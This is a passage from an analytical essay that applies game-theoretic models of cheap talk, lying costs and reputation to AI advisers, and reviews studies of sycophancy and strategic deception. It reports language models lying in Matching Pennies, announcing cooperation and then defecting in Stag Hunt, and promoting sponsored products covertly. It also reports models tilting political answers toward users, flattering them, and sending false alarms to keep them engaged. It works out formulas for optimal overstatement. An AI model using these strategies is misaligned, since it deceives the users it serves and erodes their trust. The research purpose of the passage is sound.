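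The main game is Matching Pennies. Two players each choose A or B. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so they have no interest in common. The model chooses first, then writes a free-form message to the other player, who has not seen the choice and moves last. A model that chose A and writes "I've decided to choose B" has made a false statement. Two people and another language model classified the messages. A message that did not name a move could not count as false.

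Taylor and Bergen compared this game with four variations, running each version 144 times per model. The table shows how many models made significantly more false statements in the main game than in each variation.

| Variation | Models with more false statements in the main game |
|---|---|
| Both players earn nothing whatever they do | 11 of 18 |
| The other player has already moved when the model writes | 11 of 18 |
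| The prompt adds "Remember that lying is morally wrong" | 8 of 18 |
| Stag Hunt, in which both do best by cooperating | 4 of 18 |

Every model made some false statements, but many made more when a lie could influence the result. The reminder about lying eliminated false statements in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still made them at a fairly high rate.

The evidence for Stag Hunt is weaker, and the paper's results list four models with a significant difference while its discussion counts only one. Models had a separate motive for many of their false statements in this game. In 244 trials a model announced the cooperative move and then took the safe one, while in only 66 it did the reverse. If the partner believes the announcement and cooperates, the model loses nothing by playing safe.

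In Matching Pennies, the highest rate of false statements was about one half. A model that always lied would be as informative as one that never did, since its opponent could reverse every message. But if the model chooses A and B equally often and half of its statements are false, its opponent learns nothing from them, which is the babbling equilibrium for two players with opposed interests. Taylor and Bergen consider a similar explanation but say that it would need much stronger evidence.

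Models trained to reason made more false statements in the main game than their closest counterparts without that training. This was true of the Thinking version of Qwen 3 30B compared with the Instruct version, and of Magistral compared with Mistral Small. Models that scored higher on two separate reasoning tests also tended to respond more to whether they could gain by lying, with significant correlations between 0.5 and 0.6. The correlations cover fewer than 20 models, many of them now old, and reasoning models differ from the others in more than one way.

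The main limitation of this experiment as evidence about advice is that the model hid its own move in a contest, where it had no duty to advise anyone. A shopping assistant that misdescribes a laptop misreports a fact about the world to someone who asked for help. Training may discourage this more strongly than hiding a move in a contest, but the experiment does not test that.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) also studies messages about moves, but between pairs of small models playing ten rounds. One of the games is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player gains in any single round by breaking a promise to cooperate. Allowing messages still raised the rate of mutual cooperation by at least 26 percentage points. The models may have had good reason to keep their promises, since a partner could retaliate in the next round. The paper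 measures how often a model switched moves between rounds, which fell from 64 to 19 per cent across all the games. It does not score whether the models kept their promises.

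## Lying costs and readers who take words literally

If a language model observes a need of 0.40, has a bias of 0.12 and writes "0.52", its statement is false in English but not in Crawford and Sobel's game. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) points out that the standard model of cheap talk contains no liars, because lying requires a shared understanding of what words mean. A chatbot and its user have that understanding, and developers train chatbots not to state falsehoods. This training may give the chatbot a reason not to write "0.52", and the shared understanding may lead the user to believe the number.

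### A penalty for false statements

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a lying cost to the uniform-quadratic game. If the user needs θ, the assistant writes the number m and she buys a, the assistant's loss is

(a − θ − b)² + k(m − θ)².

The new term grows with the distance between the number and the truth. The weight k sets how much that distance matters, and at k = 0 the game is cheap talk again.

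Kartik attributes people's lying costs to audits, the work of falsifying evidence and a dislike of lying. Training works somewhat like an audit. If raters catch a fixed share of false statements and punish large errors more than proportionately, a model trained on their ratings may behave as if it had a lying cost of this shape. The size of k probably varies between models, since Taylor and Bergen's reminder that lying is wrong worked much better on some than on others.

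Suppose for now that needs have no upper or lower limit. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, show that the user can then learn her need exactly, although every message is false. To see why, suppose the assistant always overstates by c, and the user knows this and subtracts c. If the assistant writes ε more than usual, she buys θ + ε, and its loss is

(ε − b)² + k(c + ε)².

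The assistant has no reason to change its rule only if this loss is smallest at ε = 0. The derivative there is −2b + 2kc, which is zero when

c = b/k.

When the user needs θ, the assistant writes θ + b/k. A slightly larger number would move the purchase towards the laptop the assistant prefers, but the extra lying cost would cancel the gain. The user subtracts b/k and buys exactly what she needs. If needs start at 0 and have no upper limit, the assistant instead tells the truth when the need is 0, and its overstatement rises towards b/k as the need grows.

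The assistant gains nothing from these lies, and its total lying cost is k(b/k)² = b²/k. Halving k doubles the overstatement, which doubles the total cost. But the assistant can't simply stop lying, because the user would still subtract the overstatement they expect. With b = 0.12 and k = 1, a user who reads an honest "0.40" subtracts 0.12 and buys 0.28.

### Running out of numbers

The laptop shop's most powerful machine sets an upper limit of 1 on both needs and claims. The assistant has to overstate nearly every user's need, so it runs out of larger numbers near the top. With b = 0.12 and k = 1, the overstated number reaches 1 when the need is 0.88. The assistant cannot give every user above that point a different number, so some of them must share a message. Kartik shows that such a limit has this effect however large k is.

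In the equilibria he studies, the assistant writes a different number for each user whose need is below some cut-off, and claims a need of 1 for everyone above it. In this example the cut-off is 0.83. If the assistant writes the number assigned to a user at the cut-off, she buys 0.83, which is 0.12 less than the assistant's preferred amount. If it writes "1", she buys 0.92, the midpoint between 0.83 and 1. That is closer to the preferred amount, but the bigger lie offsets the gain.

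Kartik's formulas give the following results for a bias of 0.12:

| Weight k | Number written for a need of 0.40 | Need above which the assistant writes "1" | User's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.0070 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.00001 |

Without lying costs, the user's loss was 0.035 in the best equilibrium and 0.0144 if she delegated. Even a weight k of 0.25 on lying costs makes advice better than delegation, and Kartik proves that this holds whenever k is at least 1/4 and the bias b is below 3/16. But the user has to know both k and b to decode the numbers, and she is even less likely to know k, or how strongly training discourages a particular model from lying.

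When lying costs are very small, the assistant gives nearly every user the highest number, but its other words can still be informative. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studies a sender who files a report that is costly to falsify and adds a remark that costs nothing. In his example, a sales agent hands in a forecast and says "I hope I haven't over-forecasted as usual". When lying costs are small enough, all agents can file the highest forecast while their remarks convey as much as in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. A shopping assistant might likewise give every laptop five stars and still reveal something about them through its adjectives.

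### The best message to a credulous user

A credulous user buys whatever number she reads. If lying is free, the assistant's loss is (m − θ − b)², which is zero when

m = θ + b.

She buys b too much and loses b², as if she had delegated. (The assistant can only write 1 when her need is above 1 − b.) A lying cost now reduces her loss directly. The assistant minimises (m − θ − b)² + k(m − θ)² by writing m = θ + b/(1 + k), so at k = 1 it overstates her need by half its bias.

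Suppose a user is credulous with probability λ and otherwise corrects for overstatement, the assistant faces no penalty for lying, and needs have no limits. Kartik and colleagues show that the assistant can then write θ + b/λ in equilibrium. If half of all users are credulous and b = 0.12, it overstates by 0.24. Users who correct for this buy what they need, while credulous users buy 0.24 too much and lose four times as much as they would if everyone were credulous. The assistant writes a higher number because some users discount it, but it stops at 0.24 because credulous users are already buying more than the amount that maximizes its payoff.

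Credulity also changes whether the retailer wants an unbiased assistant. If users correct for a bias, it only hurts the sender, but if some users are credulous, the sender can profit from misleading them. Kartik and colleagues give this as a reason for rules separating a bank's research from its investment business, since the bank may not separate them voluntarily. The same reasoning would apply to an assistant's sales commission.

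### Which explanation fits the models

The language models tested by Hasani Balyani and colleagues wrote roughly θ + b, which is the best message to a credulous receiver when lying carries no penalty. The lying-cost model predicts the same message away from the ends of the scale, but only if k is 1. There is no obvious reason why models from different companies should share that value, so the simpler explanation is that they assumed a credulous receiver. They may not have been reasoning about the receiver at all. One version of the prompt told them that they wanted the receiver to choose θ + b, and they may have just written down that target.

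The existing messages could partly test for a lying cost at the ends of the scale. With b = 0.12 and k = 1, a sender with a lying cost would overstate the lowest needs by almost nothing and a need of 0.1 by about 0.10, then jump to "1" at a need of 0.83. A sender writing for a credulous user would add the full 0.12 even at the lowest needs and rise gradually to 1 at a need of 0.88. A single straight line fitted to all the messages can't show this difference.

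A better experiment would tell the model how the reader will respond, which none of the three prompts did. Suppose the prompt says that she subtracts a fixed amount s before buying. The best message is then θ + (b + s)/(1 + k). For a bias of 0.12 and needs near the middle of the scale, the predictions are:

| What the prompt says about the reader | Lying is free | Lying cost with k = 1 | Model copies its target |
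|---|---|---|---|
| She buys the number she reads | θ + 0.12 | θ + 0.06 | θ + 0.12 |
| She subtracts 0.12 first | θ + 0.24 | θ + 0.12 | θ + 0.12 |

If a model responds to the reader, its number rises with s at a rate of 1/(1 + k), so the experiment would also measure k. Repeating the experiment with a prompt that stresses honesty would show whether such prompts raise the cost of lying.

### True statements that mislead

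A lying cost increases with the distance between the message and the truth, so it doesn't penalise an assistant that misleads without saying anything false. Kartik allows for this by adding vague statements to the game. The assistant incurs no lying cost if it stays silent or gives a range that contains the user's true need.

For example, the assistant can tell a user who needs 0.40 that she needs "at least 0.35". The sentence is true, so it has no lying cost, however large k is. If she takes it to mean that every need from 0.35 to 1 is equally likely, she buys the average, 0.675. A suspicious user would assume that the assistant would have named a higher figure if it truthfully could, and would buy 0.35. Kartik shows that a sender that always wants to seem the highest type gains nothing from vagueness when readers are this suspicious. Her suspicion is what protects her, since the lying cost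 is zero either way.

An assistant can also mislead by selecting among true facts. If six reviews praise a laptop and four complain about its battery, an assistant that quotes only the praise has stated nothing false. Training that punishes false statements more severely could encourage this kind of selection if it leaves omissions unpunished. A rater who has not seen the four complaints cannot penalise the assistant for omitting them.

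Conversely, a false statement does not always mislead. Srivastava and colleagues cite Sobel's finding that fully anticipated lies do not interfere with the exchange of information, and the user who subtracts b/k is an example. So a developer who wants users to end up with accurate beliefs cannot rely on counting false sentences.

### How people discount advice from an AI

Few experiments have tested whether people discount advice from an AI when they know it has a commercial interest. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports one with 2,012 frequent e-book readers. Each participant chose a Kindle book to receive afterwards, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so participants who ignored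 the promotion would have chosen a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

The last column shows what share of the books participants named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias count as zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranks sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot shows sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
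| Chatbot promotes sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot promotes them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error includes a drop of about ten points, but not the drop of about 40 points that would have brought choices back to chance.

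Participants had little reason to resist, since the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others. When the researchers offered everyone a dollar in place of the book, between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, and the share did not differ significantly between conditions. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in all three conditions where the chatbot promoted books. The drop was just as large among those who had seen the labels throughout, which suggests that many had not taken the labels into account. People may be more careful when they spend their own money on a laptop.

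Disclosure worked better in a political experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a position on one of 60 policy issues, and rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after. Support rose by 12.6 points without any disclosure and by 13.1 with a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated. The similar result is unsurprising, since at least 98 per cent of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

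Participants learned much more about the chatbot's aims from the instructions than they would from a "Sponsored" label, which may explain the larger effect. But the two experiments also differ in subject and in what they measure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr selected issues on which chatbots had been persuasive before, and they cannot say which part of the disclosure mattered. The chatbot argued with facts and evidence, some of which may have been good reasons for people to change their minds, so the remaining shift of 6.3 points does not show that they discounted its arguments too little.

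The chatbot in that experiment could not respond to the disclosure because the server did not receive participants' group assignments. A commercial sender could, and the formula with s shows that a sender who knows how much users subtract will add to its claims. A retailer that trained its assistant on sales to users who had seen a disclosure might therefore recover part of the lost effect.

People's stated trust in an AI poorly predicts whether they will follow its advice. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

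In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-5.2 or with one another. A single chat before each game raised people's cooperation with the AI from 49 to 84 per cent. Their trust was justified, because the model was rarely the first to stop cooperating. Neither experiment shows how people treat an adviser with a known conflict of interest.

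### Readers who notice only some features of a text

A user can be suspicious and reason well but still miss the relevant evidence. *LLM Semantic Signaling Game and Mechanism Design* (Zhu, 2026) models this with a sender that chooses a *semantic control*, such as a prompt, from which a language model generates the message with some randomness. The receiver scores the message on the linguistic features she can perceive, which depend on her *awareness type*. Zhu calls the resulting gaps in perception systematic blindness.

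As an illustration, suppose a retailer is equally likely to tell its assistant to be neutral or to push a laptop. The neutral assistant uses superlatives in 50 per cent of its replies and leaves out the laptop's drawbacks in 30 per cent. The pushy one uses superlatives in 60 per cent and leaves out the drawbacks in 90 per cent. For each assistant, the two habits are independent. A user who applies Bayes' rule reads a reply with superlatives and no drawbacks. If she notices only the superlatives, she puts the chance that the assistant is pushy at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or 55 per cent. If she also notices the missing drawbacks, which are the more informative feature, she puts it at 0.54/(0.54 + 0.15), or 78 per cent.

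Real messages have many such features. Zhu approximates their total score with a normal distribution, and the receiver compares how likely that score is under benign and deceptive controls. The sender can exploit whatever receivers do not notice. Zhu considers three remedies: changing which features receivers notice, penalising deceptive controls and changing the mix of receivers. The aim is an equilibrium in which all types of sender choose the benign control. In Zhu's numerical experiments, greater awareness and penalties on deceptive controls reduced successful phishing attacks.

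Unlike Kartik's lying cost, which applies to the sentence, a penalty on the control applies to the instruction. It could cover an instruction to leave out drawbacks, even if every sentence the assistant wrote was true. But someone would have to be able to inspect the instructions.

Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that much of the problem is that shoppers don't notice bias. When the chatbot promoted sponsored books without a warning, only 22.3 per cent of participants reported any bias. Those who did usually identified the right books, since 80.1 per cent of the books they named were sponsored.

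## Why an adviser agrees with the user

A commission biases every recommendation towards the more expensive laptop, whereas sycophancy biases each one towards what the user already favours. A sycophantic assistant tells a user who wants a powerful machine that she needs one, and tells a user who wants a basic machine that a basic one will do. Its bias could average zero over all users, so no single correction would help them. In economic models of such advisers, the adviser agrees because it gains when the listener is pleased, impressed or willing to stay, not because it values agreement itself.

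### Matching the evaluator's opinion

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) studies firms that pay workers according to a supervisor's subjective judgement. The firm wants the worker to investigate carefully, but can only check the worker's report against the supervisor's opinion. This check rewards effort, because two careful people who look at the same facts tend to reach similar conclusions, but it also rewards the worker for guessing what the supervisor thinks.

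Suppose a user rates the laptop assistant in this way, and its payoff falls with the square of the gap between its answer and her opinion. From its own evidence, the assistant estimates her need at 0.40, with an error variance of 1 in some small unit. Her opinion of her need is less accurate, with an error variance of 4. She opens the chat by saying she probably needs about 0.80, a report of her opinion with a further error variance of 5. The errors are normal and independent, and before this evidence every need seemed equally likely.

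An assistant whose only goal is accuracy would still give her message a weight of 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or one tenth, because her opinion contains information about her need. It would answer 0.44. An assistant whose goal is a good rating has to predict her opinion instead of her need, so it gives her message a weight of (1 + 4)/(1 + 4 + 5), or one half, and answers 0.60.

| What the assistant knows about her opinion | Most accurate answer | Answer with the best expected rating |
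|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Her message, "about 0.80" | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| That it is exactly 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Rating by comparison does no harm if the assistant cannot tell what the rater thinks. If it knows her opinion exactly, it repeats that opinion, and its answer no longer reflects its own evidence. The distortion is greatest for users who know least, because if a user's opinion were almost free of error, predicting it would be almost the same as predicting what she needs.

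A chat user knows what she wrote, which gives her one advantage over Prendergast's supervisor, who may not know what the worker has overheard. If she also knew that the assistant gives her message half the weight, she could calculate from its answer of 0.60 that its evidence pointed to 0.40. But few users could know that weight, and when the assistant simply repeats her opinion, she can't recover its evidence from the answer.

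Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honesty. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, also expect firms to make pay depend less on judged performance, and warn that monitoring supervisors' decisions can create yes men. Yet firms keep using subjective evaluation because, as Prendergast (1999) notes, a contract can't easily specify everything a complex job involves. Developers use human raters for much the same reason. If they trained less on ratings, they would weaken both the pressure to agree and the pressure to be useful.

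*"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) disputes that a firm has to choose between effort and honest reports, and shows that an optimally designed contract can get both. In the laptop example, a developer could ask the assistant separately for its own evidence and for its reading of the user's opinion. The developer would then calculate the 0.60 itself and reward the assistant for how close that figure came to the user's opinion. The assistant would gain nothing by misreporting its evidence, and the user could receive the accurate answer.

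### Looking well informed

An adviser may lean towards the listener's view even if nobody compares their views. In *Reputational Cheap Talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert who only wants to seem well informed, and find that such an expert generally cannot convey all of their information.

Suppose the user thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a laptop suits her. The assistant is equally likely to be a good one, whose evidence is always right, or a poor one, whose evidence is right 60 per cent of the time. It has no information about which it is, and its payoff rises with the probability she gives to its being good. If the assistant reported its evidence honestly, it would write "it suits you" 70 per cent of the time if it were good and 54 per cent if it were poor. She would therefore put the chance that it is good at 56 per cent after "it suits you" and at 39 per cent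 after "it does not suit you".

The assistant does better by telling the user that the laptop suits her, whatever its evidence. Once she realises this, she learns nothing from the answer, and babbling is the only equilibrium. The assistant earns no commission and loses nothing if she buys the right laptop. It fails to help her because she would take an unexpected answer for a mistake.

The assistant can become honest again if she later finds out whether the laptop suited her. When its evidence is against the laptop, there is a 63 per cent chance that the laptop is unsuitable, and she will think better of an assistant that turns out to be right. But if she had started out 90 per cent sure, that chance would be only 31 per cent, so the assistant would still write "it suits you", which would also be its best guess. She would not learn that her confidence should fall from 90 to 69 per cent. In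 this example, feedback restores honesty when her prior is below 80 per cent, the assistant's average accuracy.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) apply the idea to newspapers in *Media Bias and Reputation*. To seem reliable, a newspaper slants its reports towards what its readers already believe, but it slants them less when readers are likely to learn the truth from other sources. A chatbot's user will know within weeks whether she likes her laptop, but she may never learn whether she was right in a quarrel with her sister or what a tariff did to prices.

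### Telling voters what they would like to hear

An adviser concerned with its reputation leans towards what the user expects, which may differ from what she would like to be true. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI that has more information than the user about a fact that matters to her. The AI's objective includes both accuracy and her perceived welfare, meaning how well off she thinks she is, so it slants its advice towards what she would like to believe.

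A simplified model, which is not Egorov and Sonin's own specification, produces the same pattern with little algebra. A tariff has raised prices by θ per cent. The user expected μ and would like the answer to be p. The AI writes the number m, and she moves her belief to (1 − k)μ + km, where k is the weight she gives the answer. A better-informed user has a lower k because she relies more on what she already knows. The AI's loss is

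(m − θ)² + (her new belief − p)²,

and it is smallest when

m = [θ + k(p − (1 − k)μ)] / (1 + k²).

The *responsiveness* of the answer is the amount by which m rises when the true figure rises by one point. It equals 1/(1 + k²), compared with 1 for an honest answer.

Suppose the tariff raised prices by 5 per cent, and a supporter and an opponent of the tariff both expected that. The supporter would like the figure to be 2 per cent, and the opponent would like 8. Both believe the answer they are given.

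| | Less informed (k = 0.8) | Better informed (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Answer to the supporter | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Answer to the opponent | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Supporter's belief afterwards | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Opponent's belief afterwards | 6.2 | 5.6 |

Two people who agreed on the truth now disagree about it, as Egorov and Sonin predict for users who underestimate the AI's incentive. The better-informed pair get more informative and less political answers, as their model also predicts. The AI has little influence on what better-informed users believe, so flattering them makes its answers less accurate and achieves little.

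Egorov and Sonin's most surprising result, which concerns echo chambers, is that political distortion is milder when a user's wishes and prior beliefs coincide, and matters most when they diverge. In the simplified model, suppose the better-informed supporter had expected 2 per cent, the figure she wants, instead of 5. The AI would then tell her 4.4 instead of 3.8, because it can be more accurate when she already believes something close to what she would like. If she had expected 8, it would have told her 3.2.

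This may explain why *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a moderately sycophantic AI made people's choices less polarised, which seems to contradict the prediction of polarisation. Only 6 of 249 experts foresaw both that a sycophantic AI would depolarise choices and that sycophancy itself would push towards polarisation.

Suppose the better-informed supporter starts out believing 2 and the opponent 8, in line with their wishes. The AI tells the supporter 4.4 and the opponent 5.6, and their beliefs move to 3.2 and 6.8. The gap between them shrinks from 6 points to 3.6, although an honest AI would have reduced it to 3. Sycophantic advice leaves people further apart than honest advice would, but it can still contain enough information to bring them closer together. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests a similar explanation, and adds that participants may have adjusted for the sycophancy.

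### When seeing through the tilt makes things worse

In Egorov and Sonin's model, a sophisticated user anticipates the AI's incentive and corrects for the predictable political tilt in its answers. She still learns less than she would from an honest adviser, because the answers depend less on the truth. Her sophistication can even make the AI's answers less informative.

The simplified model shows one way this can happen. Suppose the user reads answers imprecisely, as people do with phrases like "a moderate effect", and the variance of her reading error is a quarter of the variance of her initial uncertainty. If she took answers at face value, she would give them a weight of 0.8 under Bayes' rule, and the AI's responsiveness would be 0.61. If she knows the AI's rule, she realises that a small difference between answers reflects a larger difference in the facts, so she reacts more strongly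 to each answer.

That gives the AI more influence over her beliefs, and the AI mutes its answers further. The process settles at a weight of 1 and a responsiveness of 0.50, which leaves her with 50 per cent of her initial variance. The figure would have been 40 per cent if the AI had kept writing for credulous users, and 20 per cent if it had been honest.

This result depends on the size of the reading error. If the error were much larger, knowing the rule would lead her to give the answer less weight, and the AI would become more responsive. With no error, she could work out the truth from the answer under any rule she knew, as long as the answers still varied with the facts. The argument also assumes that the AI knows how sophisticated she is, which a chatbot could learn only from her messages or from training on many users like her.

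DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) provide some evidence that users discount what a model tells them when they know it is biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28 per cent less persuasive. But a sycophantic AI is biased towards the user, and people may be slower to suspect an answer they like.

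Princeton researchers tested whether ChatGPT tilts its answers in this way and described the audit in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 users in five states asked political questions through their own accounts. They asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats on and twice with it off. Two language models then rated the slant of every answer without being told which setting had produced it.

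With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers repeated the audit with 167 users a week after the election, and *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports a shift of 0.08 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07). Both analyses are preliminary, but they suggest a small tilt, at least when the chatbot has to infer a user's politics from old conversations.

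The audit cannot show why the answers moved, because Democrats and Republicans differ both in what they want to be true and in what they expect. Egorov and Sonin propose varying the two separately, and show that this can measure the AI's responsiveness to the truth even if nobody can change the underlying fact. An experimenter would only need to change what the prompt says about the user. In the simplified model with k = 0.5, raising the figure the user wants by one point raises the answer by 0.4, and raising the figure she expects by one point lowers it by 0.2. If the true figure, the one she wants and the one she expects all rose by one point, the answer would also rise by one point. The responsiveness is therefore 1 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8.

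### Keeping the user talking

A chatbot can also gain from keeping a conversation going. In Che, Dessein and Kartik's pandering model, an adviser who fears that the client will walk away sometimes recommends one option even when another would be better for both of them. In *Sweet Little Lies*, Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026) study a similar risk of losing the user with emotional support chatbots.

In the model, the chatbot knows whether the user needs support, but the user does not. She needs it with probability p. She gains 1 − x if she keeps talking when she needs support, x if she stops when she doesn't, and 0 otherwise. She therefore keeps talking only if she thinks the chance that she needs support is at least x. The chatbot earns 1 if she keeps talking and 0 if she stops. The interesting case is p < x, where she would stop without advice.

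Unlike the cheap-talk models above, this one gives the sender commitment. The developer chooses during training how often the chatbot will tell each kind of user that she is in a bad state, and the user knows these frequencies. The best rule for engagement always tells a user who needs support that she does. It also tells this to a user who does not need support, with probability

p(1 − x) / [(1 − p)x].

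With p = 0.3 and x = 0.6, this is 2/7. Of 100 users, the 30 who need support hear that they do, and 20 of the other 70 hear the same message. Anyone who gets it has a 30/50 chance of needing support, which is just enough to make her stay, so half of all users keep talking.

| Chatbot's rule, for p = 0.3 and x = 0.6 | Users in 100 who keep talking | User's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no information | 0 | 0.42 |
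| Tells the truth | 30 | 0.54 |
| Best rule for engagement | 50 | 0.42 |
| Tells everyone they need support, and they believe it | 100 | 0.12 |

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that deception raises engagement without lowering the user's expected payoff. The table shows that this is true only in comparison with a chatbot that tells her nothing. The paper treats a truthful chatbot as equivalent to a silent one, but a user who trusted a truthful chatbot would stay when she needed support and leave when she did not. The difference of 0.12 in her expected payoff is the most she could gain from the chatbot's information. The engagement rule eliminates this gain by adding false alarms until the message is barely worth acting on.

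The same reasoning explains why sceptics receive more honest messages. If x is 0.8, a user has to be 80 per cent sure that she needs support before she will stay, so the chatbot has to send fewer false alarms. Between 7 and 8 of the 70 users who don't need support receive one, instead of 20, and total engagement falls to 37.5 per cent.

All of this depends on users knowing the rule, which in the example means knowing that two in five of the chatbot's warnings are false. If users believed every warning, they would all stay and do much worse than without the chatbot. The developer also has to be unable to change the rule later. If the chatbot could choose its words freely after seeing the user's state, it would warn everybody, and users who understood this would leave, as under the laptop assistant's commission contract.

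Pahuja and colleagues extend the model to a user who has some sense of how she feels, and argue that this self-awareness forces the chatbot to lie less. Suppose her feeling is right 80 per cent of the time. To convince users who feel fine, the chatbot can send false warnings to only 5 of the 70, and 35 users in 100 keep talking. (The paper's formula gives 12.5, which is impossible, since the 30 who need support all stay. It also leaves the user's payoff at 0.42, when under this rule it would rise to 0.51.)

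But the chatbot does not have to convince users who feel fine. If it warns everyone, its messages carry no information, and each user relies on her feelings. The 38 in 100 who feel bad are then 63 per cent sure that they need support, so they stay. Warning everyone, which involves no honesty, therefore produces more engagement than the supposedly optimal rule. Self-awareness still protects the user from the worst outcome, but it does not reliably make the chatbot more truthful.

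The chatbot in this model keeps users by telling them they are worse off than they are, rather than by flattering them. A payoff from engagement leads to sycophancy only if users prefer to stay with a chatbot that agrees with them.

### What users reward

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that users do have this preference. They first tested 11 language models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. One set of cases consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but the models on average found the writer not at fault 51 per cent of the time.

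Two experiments with 1,604 participants then tested how people respond. In one, participants read about a conflict and imagined themselves as the person asking for advice. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers made half of the chatbots sycophantic. Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality in both experiments. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

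These ratings fit each of the incentives described above. Higher quality ratings reward an assistant trained on approval, higher trust rewards one whose objective is to seem competent, and greater willingness to return rewards one whose objective is engagement. The experiments don't show that users would choose flattery if they recognised it, because each participant saw only one kind of chatbot, and those who were flattered had no honest answer for comparison. Participants also only said they intended to return, which is weaker evidence than actually returning.

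The ratings also do not reflect how the advice affected people. After discussing their own conflicts, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain that they were right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. A user might value the advice less if she rated it a month later, after seeing how the other person had reacted. Raters can also err because they do not know everything that happened, but these participants knew their own conflicts better than the chatbot did and still gave higher ratings to advice that agreed with them.

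### Paying for surprising agreement

If agreeing is the assistant's best response when it is rewarded for the user's approval, a developer could try to change the reward. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) do this in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, using a reward that depends on neither the user's opinion nor the correct answer. It uses the *Bayesian truth serum*, a method that Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004 for getting honest answers from groups of people when nobody can check the answers.

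During training, the model answers the same true/false question 64 times. The prompt includes a user who insists on one of the answers. Each response consists of an answer and a prediction of how common each answer will be. The response earns an *information score* of

log (share of responses with this answer / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of all 64 predictions. It also earns a *prediction score*, which is higher the closer its own prediction comes to the actual shares. Training then makes the responses with above-average totals more likely. Like a contract that asks a worker separately for evidence and for the boss's likely opinion, this method separates what the model thinks from what it expects others to say.

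Mytsyk and colleagues treat each response as a separate respondent with its own opinion, and an example using this approach shows why honesty is rewarded. In the example, the model's honest responses are either 75 per cent "false" or 75 per cent "true", with equal probability, and a single response is not enough to determine which. A respondent who thinks the answer is "false" predicts that 62.5 per cent will answer "false", and one who thinks it is "true" predicts 37.5 per cent. If 75 per cent actually answer "false", the geometric mean of these predictions across all respondents is 55 per cent. "False" is then more common than predicted and scores log(0.75/0.55), or 0.31, while "true" scores −0.53.

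A respondent who thinks the answer is "false" considers this case three times as likely as its mirror image, so it expects an information score of 0.10 if it answers honestly and −0.32 if it answers "true". In a large group, its prediction score is the same either way. These scores don't change if the user insists that the answer is "true".

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, as the group of responses becomes very large, a sycophantic response scores lower on average than an honest one. This holds whether the other responses are all honest or any fraction of them follow the user, provided that the predictions account for that fraction. No other shared rule would give the responses higher information scores than honesty, although they would score equally well if they all gave the opposite of what the model believed. If all 64 responses give the user's answer and predict this with certainty,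 every score is zero and training has no effect.

The theorem compares rewards and does not prove that training reduces sycophancy. It also assumes that responders form beliefs like rational agents with a common prior. Honesty here means reporting what the model believes, so a model with a false belief would be rewarded for stating it.

In the main test, a model with three billion parameters answered 100 new questions with and without pressure from a user. The pressure changed its answer 23 per cent of the time before training and 4 per cent afterwards. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent. The table compares the truth serum with other rewards and with training on examples that pair a user's opinion with the correct answer.

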